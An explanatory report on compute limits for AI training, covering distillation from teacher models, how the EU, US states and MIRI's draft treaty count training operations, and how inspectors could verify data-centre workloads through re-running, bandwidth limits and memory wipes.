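How easily a government could cut off access to these teacher models depends on who has their parameters. A company can restrict access to a closed model, and Anthropic says its newest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, according to ChinaTalk. But anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b or MiMo-V2.6-Pro, each trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, can keep using it as a teacher on their own chips.

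The best closed models are still considerably stronger than the open ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scores 47. If a government secured the closed models on the day a cap began, the models still available as teachers would be noticeably weaker. But the government couldn't recall text the closed models had already written, and developers could keep training student models on it.

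Distillation also has limits. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make overtaking hard. Another report says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

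The Chinese estimates describe student models copying teachers that improve every few months. Under a worldwide cap, the teachers would stop improving and the students would have years to copy them, so the students would probably close more of the gap than Chinese developers have. Phi-4's results suggest that a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP could match or even pass its teacher on mathematics and science, where a developer can check the answers, but fall far short on factual knowledge. For skills that can be checked, the best teacher available when the cap begins is probably a better guide to what developers can reach than the cap is, and that teacher will be stronger the later the cap is adopted.

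## Deciding which operations count toward a limit

Suppose a teacher model writes a third of the text that a student model trains on. The text improves the student, but the operations used to generate it don't directly change the student's parameters. Whoever writes a compute limit has to decide whether to count those operations toward the student's total. The same question comes up for rollouts, text the developer discarded and earlier versions of the model. Lawmakers have answered it differently, and the European Commission's answer is the most detailed.

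### What existing laws count

The laws below impose duties on developers that exceed a set number of operations, but don't forbid exceeding it. A loose definition of which operations count therefore does less harm in these laws than it would in a cap, because a developer that uses it to stay under the threshold avoids only some testing and reporting.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Recital 111, in the act's preamble, describes this total as the computation used across activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

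The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into accounting rules. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's commentary. In an annex, the European Commission (2025) starts from the general rule that developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then gives examples:

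| Compute | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
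| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them | No |

The examples do not include rollouts. The general rule suggests that they count, and so does the Commission's illustration for synthetic data, in which a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and counts the compute for generating all 100. That illustration seems to apply to rollouts, since they are also private text that a model writes for use in training. It is less clear whether grading counts. A developer is allowed to leave out the compute for training a reward model, but the Commission does not mention the compute for running one.

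The European Commission uses a narrower count for a lower threshold. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. For this test, developers count only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The Commission chose 10^23 after estimating that eight models, most with between one and four billion parameters, took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The main cap in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP, is only ten times this threshold.

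The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, used it as an interim trigger for reporting to the government and counted integer as well as floating-point operations. The order also covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

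California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the same threshold and explicitly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention generated data, so a developer could reasonably leave out the operations a teacher model used to produce it, and lawyers could argue either way about whether rollouts count.

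New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, without adding the teacher's operations to the distilled model's total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may not survive in that form.

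### What the draft treaty counts

Definitions matter more in MIRI's draft, because it would forbid runs above its caps. Scher and colleagues treat any process that optimises an AI's parameters as a training run, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, iterative self-play, and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings.

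In reinforcement learning, the "process" could mean only the updates, because nothing else changes the parameters, or the whole loop, because the updates need rollouts to learn from. The mention of self-play favours the wider reading, because counting only the updates would miss nearly all the compute in a system like AlphaGo Zero.

Neither reading covers the generation of a teacher's text, because the teacher doesn't optimise any parameters while it writes and none of the definitions connects that writing to the student's training run. The draft restricts data generation in another way. Scher and colleagues include it among the "methods used to create frontier models", and runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques. The treaty's technical body could therefore refuse to approve training on a strong model's output, however little compute it took. Its staff would have access to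 all the training data for such runs, but Erben and colleagues doubt that an auditor can easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it.

The definitions also don't settle whether several post-training runs on the same model add up toward the cap of 10^23 FLOP. If each run counts separately, a developer could do 9 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning, stop, and apply for permission to start another run of the same size.

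### One model under every rule

An invented example shows how much a limit's wording can change the compute total. A developer builds a model with 10^11 active parameters, so each token takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP to train on and 2 × 10^11 to generate. It pretrains the model on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of them written by a teacher model with four times as many active parameters. It then uses the model to generate 10 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains it on all of them. The chip time assumes H100s at 25% utilisation for training and 10% for generation.

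| Entry in the invented ledger | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 10 million |
| Teacher's writing | 5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 11 million |
| Generating rollouts | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 6 million |
| Updates on rollouts | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 7 million |
| Everything | | 2.1 × 10^25 | 34 million |

The total under each rule is:

| Rule | What the total includes | FLOP | Result |
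|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Pretraining | 9 × 10^24 | Under 10^25 |
| Parameter updates only | Pretraining, updates | 1.5 × 10^25 | Over 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues' proposal | Pretraining, updates, rollouts | 1.7 × 10^25 | Over 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, teacher's text public | Pretraining, updates, rollouts | 1.7 × 10^25 | Over 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, teacher's text private | Everything | 2.1 × 10^25 | Over 10^25 |
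| SB 53 | Pretraining, updates, perhaps rollouts | 1.5–1.7 × 10^25 | Under 10^26 |
| MIRI's draft | Pretraining, compared with its own cap | 9 × 10^24 | Nine times the cap |

This developer has to notify the Commission under any count that includes reinforcement learning updates. Even the broadest count reaches only about a fifth of the US threshold of 10^26 operations. The draft treaty would have stopped the project during pretraining.

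The choice of which operations to count matters more for models near a limit. If the developer did a tenth as much reinforcement learning, pretraining and updates would come to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding the rollouts would make 9.8 × 10^24, still below the European threshold. Adding the compute the teacher model used to generate data would bring the total to 1.38 × 10^25, above the threshold, so the developer's duties would depend on whether that compute counts.

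A developer under the treaty could pretrain the same model on 1.5 trillion tokens, again with a third of them from the teacher, and then train it on 160 billion tokens of rollouts. Pretraining would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the post-training updates 9.6 × 10^22, so both would fit under their caps if the treaty counted only operations that change the parameters. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's text would bring pretraining to 1.3 × 10^24, and counting the compute used to generate the rollouts would bring post-training to 1.28 × 10^23, putting each stage about 30% over its cap.

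The rule also affects when a developer finds out that it will cross a threshold. The developer in the ledger passes 10^25 FLOP a sixth of the way through the updates on rollouts if only updates count, but during pretraining if the teacher's text counts as well. Erben and colleagues want developers to notify the Commission when they commit chips to pretraining, but a developer may not yet know how much reinforcement learning it will do.

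### Discarded text, public text and teachers

If the teacher in the ledger had generated 50 trillion tokens and the developer had kept the best tenth, generating them would count as 4 × 10^25 FLOP under the guidelines, four times the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude all of it. They argue that one developer might keep one sample in ten and another one in a hundred, so no standard amount of compute corresponds to a training example. This is a difficulty for an outsider who sees only the finished dataset, but the developer has records of what it generated and can add them up.

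The exclusion matters even more for rollouts. Under the criteria in Erben and colleagues' annex, a developer could apparently leave out any rollout that it never trains on. If it trained on only the best of 100 attempts at each task, about 96% of the compute would go uncounted. Yet Erben and colleagues would count all of AlphaGo Zero's search, which is another way of using a lot of compute to produce a few good examples. The Commission treats discarded samples more consistently.

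The European Commission's treatment of public text is easier to exploit. It doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. The developer with the smaller reinforcement-learning stage could publish its teacher's 5 trillion tokens, about 20 terabytes at four bytes per token, and bring its total down from 1.38 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Competitors would get the data too, which might put off a company trying to avoid paperwork. But under a worldwide cap, one group with access to a strong teacher could supply everyone else.

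The compute used to generate private text counts no matter who generated the text, but a buyer may not know how much the seller used. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a set of graded answers built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A buyer would have to guess the size of the seller's model. If the developer in the ledger assumed that its teacher was the same size as its own model, it would enter 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 4 × 10^24.

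Training the teacher also took compute. A model with four times as many active parameters, pretrained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would have needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than all the entries in the ledger combined. The Commission does not count this compute, and counting it would cause problems. If the teacher has ten students and each developer adds the full amount, the regulator counts the same compute ten times. If the developers divide it, the first student's total falls whenever a new student appears. Erben and colleagues add that even someone who could measure how much a teacher improved a student would have no reliable way to convert the improvement into FLOP.

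Pistillo and Villalobos would instead multiply the student's own total by up to ten, to account for the compute saved by learning from a teacher. Microsoft's phi-4, at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, would then count as up to 8.4 × 10^24, far above the treaty's cap. Multiplying by the full ten would raise the updates in the ledger from 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, above even the American threshold. That seems too harsh for a model that got only a third of its pretraining text from a teacher, so a regulator would need a sliding scale, which nobody has measured.

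### Failed runs and successive versions

Most research compute goes into experiments, and the Commission leaves out those that improve a model only through what people learn from them. Erben and colleagues agree, because they see such work as advancing the field generally. This is reasonable for failed runs, but developers also do several runs and choose between them. Suppose the developer in the ledger runs the reinforcement-learning stage ten times with different settings and releases the best result. The other nine runs improved the product through selection, just as discarded samples do, and it is unclear from the Commission's examples whether those runs count. Under the treaty they probably do, because Scher and colleagues name large hyperparameter searches. The updates alone would then total 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

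Companies now update their models often, so a regulator also needs a rule for successive versions. Under the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing parameters adds the compute that produced them. This stops a company from avoiding the limit by splitting a large run into several smaller releases. It also means that a model under continuous development will eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if its earliest training no longer matters much.

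The rules are more lenient for a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only the modification. Under that wording, three companies in turn could each add a quarter of the original compute without becoming providers. The final model would have received 75% more training compute than the first.

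Proposals differ on when fine-tuning should count toward a limit. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning significantly improves a model's pretraining performance, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They therefore recommend counting it when it uses more than 15%. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model once the fine-tuning took 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the bill's main compute threshold, and cost over $10 million.

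Where the line is drawn could decide the result for DeepSeek-R1. Erben and colleagues put its post-training at about 20% of its compute, but Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning on its forerunner, R1-Zero, at 3.75% of pretraining compute.

If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest amount used for any one model, 10^25, because combining models tends not to create new abilities. They concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's wording seems to require the sum, 10^26.

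### Precision, chip time and money

Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a rule has to say how to count operations on numbers of different lengths. The Commission counts every operation equally. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of FLOP at 32 and 16 bits perform almost equally well. Under the draft treaty, developers use the number of operations they performed or the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two and an 8-bit operation as one, so developers could not lower their totals by switching from 16 bits to 8.

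BitNet is a harder, more extreme case. It stores most parameters as single bits and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that its training compute could be as low as 0.16 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with the usual 6. That would cut pretraining in the ledger from 9 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well under the treaty's cap. But they got 0.16 by comparing the energy that the two kinds of arithmetic use, and in the same passage they recommend counting the operations actually performed, which would include the additions. The American rules explicitly cover integer operations, but the AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer of such models could argue that its integer operations don't count.

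Estimates made from the model and its data rarely match those made from the chips. For 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If pretraining in the ledger came out 1.4 times higher when measured from the chips, the narrowest total would be 1.26 × 10^25, above the threshold instead of below it. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may really have used 1.04 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and average them. (They specify the geometric mean in one place and the harmonic mean in another, but for estimates 1.4 times apart the two differ by less than 2%.)

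A limit in chip-hours would make many of these decisions unnecessary, because it would automatically include grading, idle time and discarded rollouts. It would also give generation more weight. In the ledger, the teacher's writing and the rollouts account for 29% of the FLOP but half of the chip time, and the teacher's writing alone took longer than pretraining. But chip-hours depend on efficiency as well as the amount of work. A developer that raised its utilisation for generation from 10% to 20% would save about 8 million chip-hours and could use them for more training. The regulator would also need a conversion rate between chips, which would be difficult to set. Nvidia's H20, for example, has about a seventh of the peak speed of an H100 but generates text faster.

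Chip records are also incomplete, because a developer can measure only the hardware it controls. If it buys text from a closed model over the internet, the operations that generated the text ran on another company's chips.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also used cost, combining a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in this. There is no agreement on which costs to include, and compute gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so after three years $100 million would buy about 2.5 times as many operations.

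### How wide the count should be

The main argument for counting a wide range of operations is that developers under a limit will move compute to whatever the limit leaves out. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that every regulatory definition encourages designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. They recommend including everything by default and exempting techniques only under clear criteria. But their exemptions are large, and they end up counting less than the Commission does.

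They exempt reusable synthetic data because it keeps its value outside the training run and can help many models, as a good collection of human writing does. They also don't want to disadvantage companies that generate their own data rather than buy it. They would have the regulator adjust the threshold when better data lets developers do more with less compute.

This reasoning suits their purpose, which is to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models. The order of the leading models probably wouldn't change much if every developer left out the same operations. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10^26.

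A cap has a different purpose, which is to prevent capabilities, and a developer that wants to exceed it has an incentive to use whatever the definition exempts. The argument for treating in-house and purchased data equally is then a reason to count both. The Commission's rules for private data would work better in a treaty than Erben and colleagues' would, as long as the drafters removed the exemption for public data or regulated teacher models directly.

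Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the count of operations for how much they achieve. Besides their allowance for distillation, they propose one for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. If the developer in the ledger had pretrained this way, a regulator would treat its 9 × 10^24 FLOP as between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of such savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. That uncertainty is tolerable for a threshold, but under a limit, a developer whose run became illegal because of a disputed multiplier would have grounds for complaint.

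Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that any way of counting operations would work. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that compute is becoming a worse predictor of capability, since smaller models often beat larger ones, and that it is a poor guide to risk. Better data and methods improve models without adding to the operation count. She finds no clear scientific basis for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, questioning whether rules should depend on the cost and size of a computation or on the risks a system poses.

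Erben and colleagues reply that the European threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, and it can revise the threshold as methods improve. For a law like the AI Act, this answers much of Hooker's criticism.

A cap needs similar flexibility, and the draft treaty provides some. Its technical body could pause a monitored run that showed worrying abilities, and its head could change the FLOP limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. But the regulator would have to notice the problem in time, and no definition of training compute would help it do so.

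Counting more operations can't answer Hooker's objection, as a technique in Erben and colleagues' own report shows. The Allen Institute for AI improved its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model with direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Including it would barely raise the total even under the widest count. Wide counting is useful for large uses of compute, such as the teacher's writing and the rollouts in the ledger, which a developer needs if it wants to replace a pretraining run that a cap forbids.

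Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to take account of inference after release. Ord's objection to a two-part threshold of this kind applies here, because the same model could fall on either side of it depending on how long someone lets it reason. Customers make that choice, and the developer of an open model would have no way to know about it. Erben and colleagues would leave inference after release out of thresholds aimed at developers but count inference that is part of training, which developers do before release and have records of. Once other people are running a model, no single party can add up its total inference, so a limit on inference would have to apply to the chips or to what their owners use them for.

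## Checking what chips in a data centre are doing

A limit that counts rollouts and synthetic data works only if someone can find out how much of each a developer produced. Inspectors could ask for the developer's records, but a government that distrusts its rival will want evidence from the chips, cables and power meters. The same hardware can be used for pretraining, RL updates, rollouts, data generation and serving users.

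### What inspectors could observe

In pretraining, the chips combine their results at every step, so the cables between servers carry heavy, regular traffic. The chips also draw a lot of power for weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites BLOOM, an open language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The chips' memory also holds data used only in training, such as the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of past corrections. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for training and one or two for inference. For the 91-billion-parameter model that 10^24 FLOP can train, that means about 1.5 terabytes for training and 90 to 180 gigabytes for inference.

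RL updates look much the same, except that rollouts come in and new parameters go out at every step.

Servers that generate rollouts hardly communicate with each other, and their parameters stay fixed until the trainer sends a new version. Servers that generate data look the same, but don't receive new versions. Servers that answer users look like those generating data, except that their requests come from outside and rise and fall in number with the time of day.

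| Workload | Traffic between servers | Power | Memory | Parameters | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Heavy | High for weeks | Parameters and training data structures | Change at every step | Into the parameters |
| RL updates | Heavy | High during updates | Same as pretraining | Change at every step | Into the parameters, then to the rollout servers |
| Rollouts | Light | Fairly steady | Parameters and texts in progress | New version every step or few steps | To the graders and the trainer |
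| Data generation | Light | Fairly steady | Same as rollouts | Fixed | Into a dataset |
| Service to users | Light | Follows demand | Same as rollouts | Fixed between releases | To users |

Rollouts, data generation and serving users are all inference, and the chips do the same arithmetic for each. A 10,000-token solution to a programming problem could go to a customer, be used in a reinforcement learning update or be added to a dataset. In the invented ledger from the last section, pretraining and updates took half of the chip time. An inspector who could perfectly separate training from inference would identify only that half. The rest would look like serving users unless the inspector could trace where the outputs went.

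Even separating training from other work is harder than the table suggests. According to Ansari, programs that classify jobs by power use, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. If such a program misclassified 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, and one job in 100 was training, only about 16% of the jobs it flagged would be training. Inspectors would therefore need more evidence before accusing anyone. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on operators who try to mislead them. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detection that relies only on power use.

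In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect it to be difficult to classify workloads from such measurements when a well-resourced state runs the chips. It could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to learn from.

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. Several of them could help to tell workloads apart:

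| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Available now |
| Workload classification | Available now if the operator cooperates; otherwise needs engineering |
| Power monitoring | Available now for coarse detection; needs engineering to identify AI work |
| External limits on cluster size | Needs engineering |
| Re-running logged segments of training | Needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
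| Chips that certify what they ran | Needs research |
| Bandwidth limits built into chips | Speculative |

### Re-running declared work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a version for rival states:

1. Devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves the servers.
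2. The verifier receives only a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The operator keeps the record itself.
3. The verifier later picks some records at random.
4. The operator puts those records into a secure facility, which repeats the work and compares the results.
5. The facility reports only what the two sides agreed it would disclose, such as whether the results match.

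If one record in 1,000 is false, about 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. A state hiding a violation has to avoid detection in every check, so Cankaya argues that a small sample can deter it if the consequences of discovery would be serious enough.

A verifier can check both training and inference by repeating them, but the methods differ. For training, the operator saves the parameters at intervals and lists the data used in between, and the verifier repeats the training from one saved copy to the next. Inference takes less compute to check than to perform, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one at a time. This avoids the slow memory reads that hold up generation.

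Random checks of declared work don't reveal undeclared work. To detect it, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the operator shows that verified workloads account for nearly all the chip time at a site. If a site has a million H100-hours a month and verified work accounts for 95% of them, the remaining 50,000 hours would be enough for about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 25% utilisation, more than four times the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty. A 5% gap is therefore tolerable at a small site but not at a very large one.

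Other measurements can confirm a site's account of what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that an agreement doesn't depend on any one of them. Two layers use equipment outside the chips, one with taps on network cables and the other with analogue sensors. If a site did a lot of undeclared work, its declared work would seem unnecessarily slow, or its chips would use more power than the declared work needs.

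Re-running needs a secure facility that can handle model parameters and customers' data without leaking them, and Scher and Thiergart think this may require new hardware or very strict security. A mismatch could also come from a hardware fault, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

Repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same result even when everyone is honest, because small differences in how chips schedule and round their arithmetic can change the output. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, analysed two widely used inference programs and found that the same calculation repeated under the same conditions gives the same bits, although changing the conditions can change them. An auditor who records those conditions might therefore be able to demand an exact match.

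*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper on the ICML conference's website, handles inexact matches by measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output token. A token predicted with probability p leaves log2(1/p) bits unexplained, which is about 0.15 bits at 90% and one bit at 50%. Fewer unexplained bits leave less room for the results of undeclared work.

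A match confirms which model wrote a text, but not what the developer did with the text afterwards. To check whether it was used for training, inspectors could compare records of what monitored models wrote with the training data of monitored runs, which the draft treaty would let them see. This would work only for text that came from monitored sites and appears in the same form in both places.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, that states can't verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. One scheme would need new single-purpose devices in data centres and a facility that both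 sides have verified.

### Limiting how fast chips can exchange data

Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links would easily carry text, but not gradients, the corrections that chips exchange in training.

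Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, estimates how slow the links could be. He starts from Google, which had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. With about 100 H100-equivalents to a server rack, each rack handled roughly 6,000 tokens a second, or a little over 20 kilobytes. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore leave room for text. (Clymer's essay has 12 billion tokens passing through each rack every second, which must be a slip for every month.)

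The table shows how long it would take to send one full set of gradients for the 91-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter:

| Connection | Speed | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cables between racks | 400 gigabytes/s | 0.2 seconds |
| The draft treaty's line for linked servers | 25 gigabits/s | 29 seconds |
| Fast internet connection | 100 megabytes/s | 15 minutes |
| Clymer's limit for text | 100 kilobytes/s | 10.5 days |

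Pretraining takes thousands of updates, so a run over the slowest connection would take decades. This assumes that the training program sends every update in full, but researchers have been reducing the traffic that training needs. Ansari cites a claim that large-scale training can now be done with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and reports that startups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest runs.

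A bandwidth limit hinders rollouts and data generation much less, because their output is text. Any limit strict enough to block them would also block service to users. Clymer therefore doubts that the existing prototypes would slow reinforcement learning much. The limit would also need to rise if users wanted video or agents that work with images of a screen, and a higher limit would make training easier.

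### Inspectors, chips that report, and Article VII

Inspectors on site can count chips, check cables and seals, and confirm that a machine is switched off, but they can't see what a running chip is calculating. There is precedent for stationing inspectors at a facility. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

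Chips could report their own activity instead. An H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power, but Nvidia built them for debugging and an operator could interfere with them. Secure versions would take 5.5 to 8 years, according to estimates that Ansari cites, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years to spread widely. Scher and colleagues hope that governments already tracking existing chips could retrofit them in one to two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree about hardware checks between rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

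A secure counter would report only the total amount of computation. That total would include both rollouts and updates, which suits a count meant to cover both, but it would also include the computation used to answer customers' questions. Sealed power meters and bandwidth monitors would be easier to add, but the UN board notes that they can't certify anything about the calculation inside the chip.

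Article VII of MIRI's draft combines all these approaches. Owners of clusters above the size limit would accept continuous on-site verification, which could include inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, mechanisms on the chips, and re-running of declared work. The treaty's technical body could also limit bandwidth, processing speed or numerical precision to make permitted work easier to recognise. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. If the available methods couldn't provide enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner would have to switch them off, which would give owners a reason to make verification work.

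Article VII is meant to separate the use of existing models from the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this much easier than checking whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, and they say it is unclear how difficult monitoring inference would be. The article could therefore help inspectors find pretraining and RL updates. Rollouts would be harder to find, though a steady supply of new parameter versions would be suspicious. When a developer uses an existing model to write training data, the chips are running an existing model, which the article permits.

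### The argument over sixteen chips

The draft's cluster limit also relies on the heavy traffic between chips during training, so it hinders pretraining and RL updates far more than it hinders inference. The open model gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, so 16 unmonitored H100s could run 16 copies without exchanging any data.

Scher and colleagues set the line at 16 H100s partly because that many chips would need two years to reach the main cap, and few individuals own that many. They also considered enforcement. They think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Sixteen is well inside that difficult range, and they say the line might still have to fall to eight. They consider it safe to leave 16 chips unmonitored only if governments also ban research into better training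 methods.

A reader of MIRI's proposal objected online that its limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters was too low. The largest training runs take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform. The reader argued that, since those runs haven't caused a catastrophe, it should be enough if an unmonitored cluster would need about 50 years to match one. Allowing for tenfold better methods, that gives a limit of 64 H100s. A member of the MIRI team replied that the disagreement comes mostly from the draft's caps on training, which forbid any run above 10^24 FLOP.

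The reply is right about the arithmetic. The table uses the draft's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation:

| Unmonitored cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 64 H100s | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months |

With a line at 64, an unmonitored group could exceed the main cap in half a year, so anyone who accepts the caps has to reject the higher line. The reader's allowance for progress is also small, because at the historical rate of about threefold a year, methods improve tenfold in roughly two years, although the draft's research ban is meant to slow this.

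As another reader pointed out, 16 chips don't have enough memory to train a frontier model. But this memory limit gives little protection at the level of the cap, because 16 H100s have almost 1.3 terabytes and training the 91-billion-parameter model in the common set-up takes about 1.5.

### Confining a data centre to approved models

A stricter regime would let a data centre serve approved models and do nothing else. Clymer's essay describes measures that could fit together like this:

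1. Inspectors disconnect the fast cables between racks and install devices that record and limit the remaining traffic.
2. The developer declares which approved model each server is running.
3. The verifier repeats a sample of the requests on that model and compares the answers.
4. At intervals, the verifier has the chips fill their memory with random data that takes time to generate, then asks some of them to return parts of it at once. A chip can answer in time only if the data is already in its memory, which leaves no room for anything else.
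5. The developer reloads the approved model from a checked copy.

The output checks should detect rollouts, because a model changes during training and its answers stop matching the approved model's. The memory wipes would erase any new version of the model. Sending the 4-bit version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second would take 59 days, and every wipe would delete whatever had arrived.

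Clymer would be confident that these measures would slow training substantially only if at least one of three conditions held: verified work accounted for more than 95% of a site's computation or memory, wipes happened every few minutes, or re-running left less than 0.01% of the output traffic unexplained. Prototypes left about 1% unexplained, a hundred times that limit.

Clymer thinks that with a year to prepare, inspectors could remove the fast cables and limit bandwidth. They could probably also re-run outputs and account for most of the work. He is least sure about memory wipes, which would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a verified wipe of one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes, which is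 still far longer than Clymer's figure of a few minutes.

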